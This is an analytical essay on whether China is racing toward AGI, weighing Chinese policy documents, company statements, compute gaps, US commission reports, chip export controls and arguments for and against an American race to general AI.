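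The translation problem only slightly weakens this argument, which depends more on money and priorities than on the meaning of a phrase. The argument's age is a bigger weakness, because advisers who doubted in mid-2025 that AGI was near have since seen AI prove famous theorems, and some may have changed their minds.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), a February newsletter article, reaches a similar conclusion. It came out a month before the five-year plan, so its account of the missing AGI language needs updating. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith et al., 2025), a RAND report on Chinese industrial policy that Chan led, found that policymakers were not focused on "winning the race to AGI", though some companies were.

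Chan's argument about translation is the least convincing. Chan argues that the phrase the Politburo used in 2023 meant "general AI" and not AGI as Americans understand it, and quotes a *People's Daily* explanation that contrasts it with specialized AI. But the same passage calls general AI "strong AI" and gives it a human-like ability to draw inferences, which supports the AGI reading better than Chan's. The article's example is more modest. It describes a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, which today's models can do.

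Chan's stronger argument is that Beijing isn't acting like a government sprinting toward AGI. It has limited imports of Nvidia H200 chips to protect its own chip industry, rather than buying as many as it could get. It shows no sign of taking over data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool the country's computing power. It also promotes open models that foreigners can download, instead of keeping the country's best models secret.

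These are good tests for a short, state-run sprint. They would miss a slower effort, because a government that expects AGI in 15 years has good reason to build up its chip industry first. They would also miss a race like the American one, in which private companies own the data centers and the state mostly helps. Beijing may already be changing its policy on openness. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese laboratory leaders felt no pressure to close their models, but that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

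Chan also suggests that Beijing is calm because few people in China seem to believe that whoever gets AGI first wins everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a January 2026 meeting that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and even do better in some areas. Anyone who believes this can let the Americans make the expensive mistakes. But Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, reports a Chinese academic's warning that losing the race could weaken China's power and even its position on Taiwan.

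### The case that AGI has become central

Matthew Johnson argued the opposite in October 2025, in the Jamestown Foundation article that traces AGI back to the 2017 AI plan. He says Beijing treats breakthroughs in general models and adoption across the economy as two parts of one strategy, with AGI as the long-term aim. On this view, a policy that emphasizes using AI in factories and city services is not evidence against a drive for AGI, because adoption funds the research and builds political support for it.

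Much of the evidence depends on translation. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told its units to plan for both 通用大模型 and industry-specific models. The contrast makes it clear that 通用大模型 means general-purpose large models, such as a chatbot that anyone can use. But Johnson concludes that the meeting wrote AGI into national industrial strategy. Johnson similarly describes the AI+ plan's targets for devices and agents as "AGI-linked targets".

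Johnson also finds evidence in remarks by Xi that don't mention AGI. He admits that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, but thinks the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, and he takes Xi's April 2025 call to gain the advantage in AI as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. If a speech counts as evidence whether or not it mentions AGI, no speech could count against the theory.

The local evidence is better, though uneven. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for 通用人工智能 in 2023, but these were for applications and look like ordinary industrial promotion under a fashionable name. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is stronger evidence. The city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020, and its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which is AGI however the Chinese term is translated.

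CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers and concluded that China was moving toward "broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy". Another CSET report, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), found that leading state-funded institutes were looking for routes to AGI other than large language models. They were studying embodied AI, which learns by acting in an environment.

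The state does fund AGI research, and Johnson is right that it wants the best models as well as the widest use. But governments have funded fusion research for decades without building their energy policy around it. To show that AGI is central, Johnson would need a national target or budget that depends on it, and the documents he cites from before October 2025 contain neither. The five-year plan's clause supports him slightly, but planners use phrases like "explore paths" for research topics.

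### What happens behind military secrecy?

Neither side has access to Chinese defense planning. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted to having no insight into the defense sector, and Johnson doesn't cite a defense plan. Both sides should therefore be less confident.

How much the lack of public evidence matters depends on how visible a secret program would be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a program exists, and a 60% chance that it would leave public traces if it did. Finding no traces lowers the chance that it exists to about 4%. If the program had only a 20% chance of leaving traces, the chance would fall to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why public silence is stronger evidence against a huge project than a small one. An effort on the scale of the leading American laboratories would need enormous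 amounts of electricity, tens of thousands of chips and many well-known researchers, while the PLA could hide a team of 50 people who adapt downloaded models.

### Laboratories that do want AGI

Chinese company leaders talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Chan collected their statements. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, said its original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he wanted to make a "moonshot" attempt at AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, so there is no doubt about how to translate his term. He expects AI to then advance to superintelligence that improves itself.

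Some laboratories were working on that idea by 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with American companies in self-improving AI. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The same writer suspects that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

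A company's talk of AGI can also be advertising. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and calls AGI a business buzzword in that setting. Wu had cloud services to sell, and a young company that needs investors has reason to announce an ambitious goal. Liang's statement is more believable because DeepSeek gives away its main models and has done less than its rivals to make money from them.

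The state may not share these companies' goals. Johnson cites Wu's speech as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable, but Wu was speaking for Alibaba. Liang has met Xi, and Yan Junjie of the AI company MiniMax has attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. These meetings show that leaders value the companies, but perhaps only because they make good products.

When the state builds computing clusters and supports "frontier exploration", it helps DeepSeek and Zhipu pursue their own goal of AGI, whatever officials expect in return. China could therefore end up with AGI without ever making it a national aim, if its companies can get enough chips.

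### The computing gap

Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* reports that Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories work with ten to a hundred times as much.

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips, not electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

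By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, near the lower end of Lin's range. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger, by which time the model might be out of date. This comparison covers only these two sites. Companies in either country could spread a training run over several data centers, though the links between them would slow it down.

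Greater efficiency makes up for part of the gap. Xinhua reports tests in which Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max cost about 60% less per task than its predecessor. If cost is proportional to computing, the same chips can now do two and a half times as many tasks. Offsetting a factor of 14 would take almost three such improvements in a row, and American models would have to become no more efficient in the meantime. But Xinhua also reports that OpenAI's latest model costs less per task than the one before.

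### Is adoption a preference or a response to scarcity?

If China emphasizes adoption only because it lacks chips, its policy could change as soon as Chinese factories make enough of them. *China is running multiple AI races*, an essay from Chan's newsletter High Capacity, says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses because of both "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus".

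The history suggests that Beijing focuses on applying AI out of preference rather than because it lacks chips. Chan points out that AI+ closely resembles "Internet+", a 2015 policy that pushed the internet into industry and public services years before Washington restricted AI chips. The leadership is also pressing laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to *China Bulletin April 2 2026* from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress. This pressure makes China's chip shortage worse, and a government that cared above all about reaching AGI soon would let laboratories use whatever chips worked best.

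Mass adoption would not obviously save chips, either. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a token takes roughly three times as much computing in training as in use. If 70% of China's 1.4 billion people each used 100,000 tokens a day through their agents, a model of V3's size would need about twice as much computing every day as it took to train. But a shortage of the best chips still favors adoption, because serving users is easier to divide among many smaller sites and weaker chips, while training a leading model needs thousands of fast chips that work closely together.

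There is also direct evidence that Beijing would do more if it had more computing power. In 2023, as the leadership took up 通用人工智能, Heide found that policymakers were worried about a shortage of advanced computing. In 2026 the State Council called for very large clusters. Both suggest that officials want more computing power than they have, though the clusters could run models for users as well as train them.

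Beijing probably sets its targets in terms of use because it prefers to see AI widely adopted, while Chinese companies train smaller models than they would like largely because chips are scarce. The best test will come when Huawei can supply many more chips. If most of them go to hospitals, factories and city governments, the preference is real. If the state steers them to a few laboratories for enormous training runs, much of the talk about adoption was a response to the shortage.

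## How has Washington read Chinese intentions?

American officials have usually described China as racing to lead in AI as a whole, and they have rarely produced evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI. The best-known claim of a race to AGI accompanied a congressional commission's report in November 2024, but the report's evidence about China concerned chips, cloud computing, industrial policy and specialized military systems.

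### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their *Final Report* (2021), the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They thought China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They cited Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the PLA's interest in intelligentized war, such as the use of drone swarms against the US Navy.

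This was a fair reading of what PLA officers were writing, and it mostly concerned specialized AI. The commissioners proposed remedies that fitted the evidence. They wanted the US military to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, but they did not ask for a crash program to build AGI.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard testimony from Kania, Blasko and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating,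 the highest priority in American defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

Nearly all of the chapter's discussion of China is about industry. It covers the 2017 plan, the shock of AlphaGo and ChatGPT, an early version of AI+, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and new data centers in western China. The military applications it lists (unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and cognitive warfare) could all use specialized AI. The commissioners also found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, so their own evidence didn't show China ahead in any race to AGI.

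One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found that it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. He later joined the State Department and launched Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains.

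Lovely also noticed that the two halves of the commission's definition of AGI are incompatible. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet only the first half. A government could therefore declare the project finished years earlier or later than another reader of the definition would.

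Some of Lovely's evidence is weaker. Lovely points out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which looks like ordinary growth. Lovely converts this to about $190 billion, but at the commission's exchange rate of 7.25 yuan to the dollar it is only $138 billion, which helps the argument. However, Lovely leaves out the plan's second target, 10 trillion yuan for related industries. Both targets measure sales, though, and neither requires any particular level of AI.

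A commenter named Seth replied to Lovely that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Beijing privately wanted in 2024. Lovely answered that a commission with this assignment had looked and found nothing, which is itself evidence. Both points are reasonable. The chapter is based on a hearing, conversations with experts and open sources, so the commissioners could easily have missed a secret program. But if they had no evidence of one, Helberg should have presented the race to AGI as a suspicion.

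In February 2025 two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the idea in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". That November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission applies AI to scientific research, using the government's laboratories and data, and the order doesn't set AGI as its goal. The order's text, in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, begins by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and offers no Chinese evidence for the claim.

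### The commission's staff describe a different race

In March 2026 Luong, one of the commission's own analysts, gave a very different account of Chinese aims in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026). The paper separates AGI from "general AI", its translation of 通用人工智能. Luong says Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI that raises productivity and adapts to particular industries, without equating it with human intelligence. This reading follows CSET's rule for translating the term, but the rule has exceptions. Fan Yaolin's later article in *Guangming Daily*, for example, clearly used the term to mean AGI.

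The title refers to two loops through which China might lead without building the best model. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories release open models, many developers adopt and improve them, and the laboratories learn from the improvements. In the physical loop, factories and robots that use these models produce data that American laboratories can't buy or copy, and Chinese laboratories use it to improve the next models. American chip controls mainly affect the digital loop. If the physical loop works as Luong expects, China could gain a lasting advantage in AI for manufacturing even if the controls succeed.

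The paper's figures also make a Chinese sprint to AGI look unlikely in 2025. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate of the Chinese figure is $98 billion. In Luong's comparison, the largest American training run (xAI's Grok 4) used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max).

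Luong still describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI, and leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or a response to scarcity. The paper is an analyst's work, so it doesn't withdraw the commission's recommendation. But the commission has called for a race to AGI in one document and described China as competing mainly through adoption in the other.

### The Pentagon's annual report

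Congress requires the Pentagon to report on the Chinese military every year. These reports' accounts of multi-domain precision warfare are close to what PLA writers say, and they are evidence of what the PLA expects from specialized AI.

Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) says that the December 23, 2025 edition of the Pentagon's report, the 25th in the series, concentrates on new developments and omits much of the general background. The new material on AI was about language models, and DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that the Pentagon saw Beijing catching up with the United States in generative AI. This assessment of general-purpose AI capability was right about the trend, but a smaller gap between the two countries' chatbots doesn't show what either government wants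 to use them for.

The report's tone was fairly calm. "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China," the Pentagon wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. It said it wanted only to stop any country from dominating the United States or its allies in the Indo-Pacific. An official who believed that China was about to gain a decisive technology would probably have written more urgently.

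### What politicians and company leaders cited

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and for much of that year Washington relied on it more than on any other evidence from China. In April the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which accused the company of sending Americans' data to China through its general-purpose chatbot, censoring the chatbot's answers and probably copying American models to build it.

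In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He wanted to deny China the millions of chips it would need to build such a system. His evidence about China was the quality of DeepSeek's models and the chips the company had. He did not cite a government plan for AGI or quote DeepSeek's founder, who had named AGI as the company's goal.

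Others used "race" to mean a competition for customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in May 2025 that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. This view is much closer to Beijing's own emphasis on adoption. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, worried in a May 2025 interview with The New York Times that an American pause might leave people "enslaved" to Chinese AI, but he gave no evidence of a Chinese plan to do this.

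Business interests may influence which of these dangers a company emphasizes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, citing American regulation and China's cheaper energy. He softened the statement the same day. Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Either man could be right, but neither had special knowledge of Beijing's intentions.

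By late 2026 at least one prominent figure had shifted his focus from competition between countries to the risk of losing control of AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warns against a "handover" of society to AI. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence, whichever country builds it.

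| Document | Chinese evidence | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 commission's *Final Report* | 2017 AI plan, PLA drone swarms | Mostly specialized |
| USCC, November 2024 | Industrial plans, chips, cloud computing, military uses | AI industry as a whole and specialized military AI |
| *DeepSeek Unmasked*, April 2025 | DeepSeek's chatbot | General-purpose |
| Genesis Mission order (Ballotpedia), November 2025 | None in its claim of a race | Not specified |
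| Pentagon report (DefenseScoop), December 2025 | Progress in language models | General-purpose |
| Luong, March 2026 | Open models, AI+, factory data | General-purpose and specialized |

### The "Super Intelligence" order

American official language has become harder to interpret since September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new name covers all AI, because the order uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law. That law, which Giella quotes, defines it as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. A spam filter meets this definition, and so does a program that estimates how many truck tires a depot will need.

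Outside the government, superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Six days before the order, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted that Trump was reusing an existing term of art. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that agencies have to use the new term although the legal definition hasn't changed. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition to Trump, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

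The most likely mistake is to read an ordinary statement about AI as a claim about superhuman machines. In August 2026, an American official's statement that China was putting Super Intelligence on its warships would have been astonishing, but in October it might have referred to software that recognizes ships on radar. When Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in November that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on human control of "military SI", it was using the new name for all military AI.

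The order makes the confusion worse. Its definition covers every kind of AI, but its introduction praises "today's frontier systems" for doing much more than imitating human intelligence and presents them as the start of a new era. Someone who reads only the introduction could conclude that the US government believes superintelligence has arrived.

Usage also varies between documents. The order covers websites, letters and policy papers but not statutes, and agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued. Giella found both terms on a single State Department page about Pax Silica. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to keep "SI" for systems at or near actual superintelligence, so the abbreviation would mean different things in Congress and the executive branch. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organizations to have trouble matching the new term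 to unchanged laws.

This is the reverse of the problem with 通用人工智能. A Chinese analyst who translates "Super Intelligence" literally, as 超级智能, will conclude that the US government has begun to promote superintelligence in nearly every agency, and might advise Beijing to respond. An American who counts the phrase in official statements will see a sudden jump in October 2026 that is unrelated to China or to any technical advance.

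### Chip controls

Export controls are the most important policy to come out of these readings. When the Commerce Department introduced the main controls on AI chips in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous weapons. This justification describes intelligentization without using the term, and it concerns specialized AI at least as much as general AI.

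Since then, the department has tried to close the routes by which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips. If a Chinese laboratory wants to import 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, the seller needs a license. The laboratory could instead have a subsidiary in Malaysia buy them, but in May 2026 the department confirmed that this sale needs a license too, under a requirement dating from November 2023, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The laboratory could also rent the chips from a Malaysian company and use them over the internet. To address this, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*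 (November 2026).

The November rule will mostly affect large general-purpose models, because these need the most computing power. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. But a PLA laboratory that wants 16 chips to study radar images has little need for a foreign data center. The rule could still slow the PLA indirectly, since its contractors build on models from civilian companies.

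At the same time, Washington has allowed sales that are hard to explain if it thinks a race to AGI is close. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set out conditions for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. They include enough supply for American customers, checks against unauthorized remote use, and a cap on shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers bought 200,000 H200s, up to 100,000 could go to China. Working together with perfect efficiency, those chips could supply in 28 hours the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 model.

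The sales make more sense if the race is for customers, because every Chinese laboratory that uses Nvidia chips is one less customer for Huawei. Washington seems to hold both views, and the controls reflect whichever view is stronger at the time. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

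### The distillation advisory

A laboratory with few chips can save computing power through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

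The distillation accusation concerns general-purpose models, and it fits poorly with the idea that China is racing to be first. A laboratory that learns mainly from the answers of another company's models will usually stay behind that company, and it needs other methods, such as learning from its own experiments, to overtake it. If distillation explains most of China's progress, China is a fast follower, which is how Tencent's chief scientist described Chinese teams in January 2026.

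Sources disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The official's view also suits a government that wants to believe its rival can't innovate. Luong credits Chinese laboratories with developing and popularizing training methods that American companies now use, and distillation wouldn't explain those contributions.

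### What Trump and Xi agreed

While Washington tightened the rules on chips, it also began to treat military AI as a shared danger. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios called it a "super intelligence" dialogue in its headline, using the administration's new term.

Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had said almost the same about AI in general in Shanghai in July, so the Chinese wording doesn't show any new commitment on weapons.

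US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the more specific claim that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put that in their written summaries. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but no text shows whether Beijing understood it the same way.

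Even a written version would need to define "involved". If an officer approved only the list of targets, as Gao and Chen's targeting model might allow, Beijing could say that a human had been involved in every strike. An American negotiator who had meant that a human must approve each strike could not cite the text to object.

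## Does the Chinese record justify a race to general AI?

The open Chinese record is weak support for a race to AGI. It shows a military that mostly buys specialized AI and adapted language models, and a state that funds some AGI research without a target or a deadline. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, similarly found that AGI was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was not yet the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Chan's April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), again denied that AGI was the goal of Chinese policymakers.

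Americans who accept all of this could still want to race to general AI, because China might decide to do so later. Others think the contest is about putting AI to use, or that an American race would provoke China to race too.

### Racing as insurance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". The second claim is about China's capabilities, not its intentions.

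Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, trace the case for it to four assumptions, one of which is that a rival is racing or probably will. Someone who wants to race as insurance can replace that with a weaker assumption:

1. AGI may be possible soon.
2. The first country to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country.
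3. The United States would be in grave danger if China had that advantage.
4. Washington can't be sure what Beijing intends, and might find out too late to catch up.
5. So the United States should get AGI first, whatever China intends now.

Recent progress has made it much harder to deny that AGI may come soon. It is more doubtful that AGI would give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how this could happen. Once AI automates AI research, each generation of models would help build the next, and a small lead would grow quickly. The leader could then disrupt its rivals' AI programs and develop new weapons.

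But the leader would still face nuclear weapons. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) summarize his reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a superintelligence might try to find every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile, but the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race might be far richer and stronger than China and still be unable to attack it safely.

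The best reply to the insurance argument is that racing carries its own risk, which is worth taking only if the danger from China is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage first, and that an American sprint would cut this to 2% but raise the chance that humans lose control of AI by four percentage points. If the two disasters are equally bad, the sprint leaves the United States worse off. Now suppose China is secretly sprinting, so that its chance is 30% without an American sprint and 10% with one. The sprint then removes 20 points of risk, which easily justifies adding four. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on China's intentions, although the insurance argument was supposed to hold whatever they were.

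The United States may also already have most of the protection that a race would offer against China reaching AGI first. Its companies lead in AI and have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so at their present pace they would probably get there first. A government crash program like the one the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024 would have to add enough to that lead to justify the extra danger.

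An American race to general AI might also help China. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that spies could likewise help a rival keep pace with an American AI project. China would get less use from a stolen model if it lacked the chips to run it widely, but the theft would still shorten the lead the United States had taken risks to gain.

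RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* makes a more modest case for preparing under uncertainty, arguing that governments often see a shock coming but fail to plan for its worst form. That is a good reason to protect laboratories from spies and prepare for a Chinese breakthrough, but neither requires a race to general AI.

### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to be first is mostly the wrong contest. In a newspaper interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he expects a "diffusion marathon", in which AI gradually spreads through an economy over decades, to decide the outcome. His argument runs roughly as follows:

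1. Great powers rise and fall mainly through long-term economic growth.
2. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, raises growth only as it spreads through many industries.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. So the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads useful AI most widely, even if another country invents it.

Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. Britain led in steam power, as UBS notes in its summary of his work, but the United States and Germany later overtook it. Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, while the United States gained more from spreading machine tools and ordinary engineering skills across its factories.

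These cases are about economies. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his findings had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security, so a military version of the argument needs its own evidence.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues (2026), examines whether AI favors quantity over quality, finding over hiding, central over local command, and attack over defense in cyberspace. On quantity, it uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

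ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the study with a battle between 300 jets and 950 cheap drones, in which each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic one. At that ratio, three robotic fighters cost 64% as much as one J-20, so the side with more aircraft can also spend less.

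ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but that depends on the square law's strong assumption that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. If the battle were a series of separate duels, strength would be quality times number, and the jets would win by 2,700 to 950. Real battles fall between these two cases, and many cheap drones lack the range to reach a distant battle.

Still, the study bears directly on a race to AGI because it examines war once human brainpower is no longer the bottleneck. Even then, Burdette and colleagues expect numbers, deception and organization to matter. AI could coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic for the side trying to hide, and even a superintelligence can't analyze information it doesn't have. They think the advantage may go to the military that reorganizes best, as Sheng and his co-authors also expect in *PLA Daily*.

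It is less clear whether mass-produced unmanned systems favor China or the United States. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* argues that if machines do most of the fighting, victory will go to the country that can build millions of them, which today is China. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could help the United States deter or defeat an enemy with larger forces. Both could be right if cheap drones helped American forces survive the first weeks of a war and Chinese factories mattered more in a long one.

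American procurement is a weakness in either case. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that US procurement can't keep up with how fast China adapts. Three CSET researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Hvylya's summary, *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, they describe the PLA as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and betting on incremental gains.

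China's lead in civilian adoption is easy to exaggerate. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft estimates from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China. China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is much larger. According to ChinaTalk, Ding thought in 2023 that China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. In the Hoover Institution's October interview *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa also doubted that China was as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. Someone can therefore accept Ding's theory without concluding that the United States is losing.

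The most serious objection to Ding's theory is that AI, unlike the steam engine, might design better versions of itself. Rendall and colleagues think it may already be in the early stages of doing so, since coding agents now do crucial work in AI engineering. If this speeds up enough, the leader's models could improve faster than a follower can put older ones to use. Ding's historical cases can't settle whether that will happen, because none of them involved a technology that could improve itself.

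### Could American racing start a Chinese race?

Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could provoke the Chinese effort it wants to beat. They draw on the security dilemma, in which one country arms for its own safety and its rival, feeling less safe, arms too.

1. China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.
2. If the United States sprinted for a decisive advantage, Beijing could not be sure that it would use the advantage only for defense.
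3. An American sprint would therefore make a Chinese one more likely.
4. A race would make war and loss of control more likely for both countries.
5. So the United States should avoid provoking a race and should work on safety, both alone and with China.

In September 2026 Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An anxious official in Beijing might take this literally.

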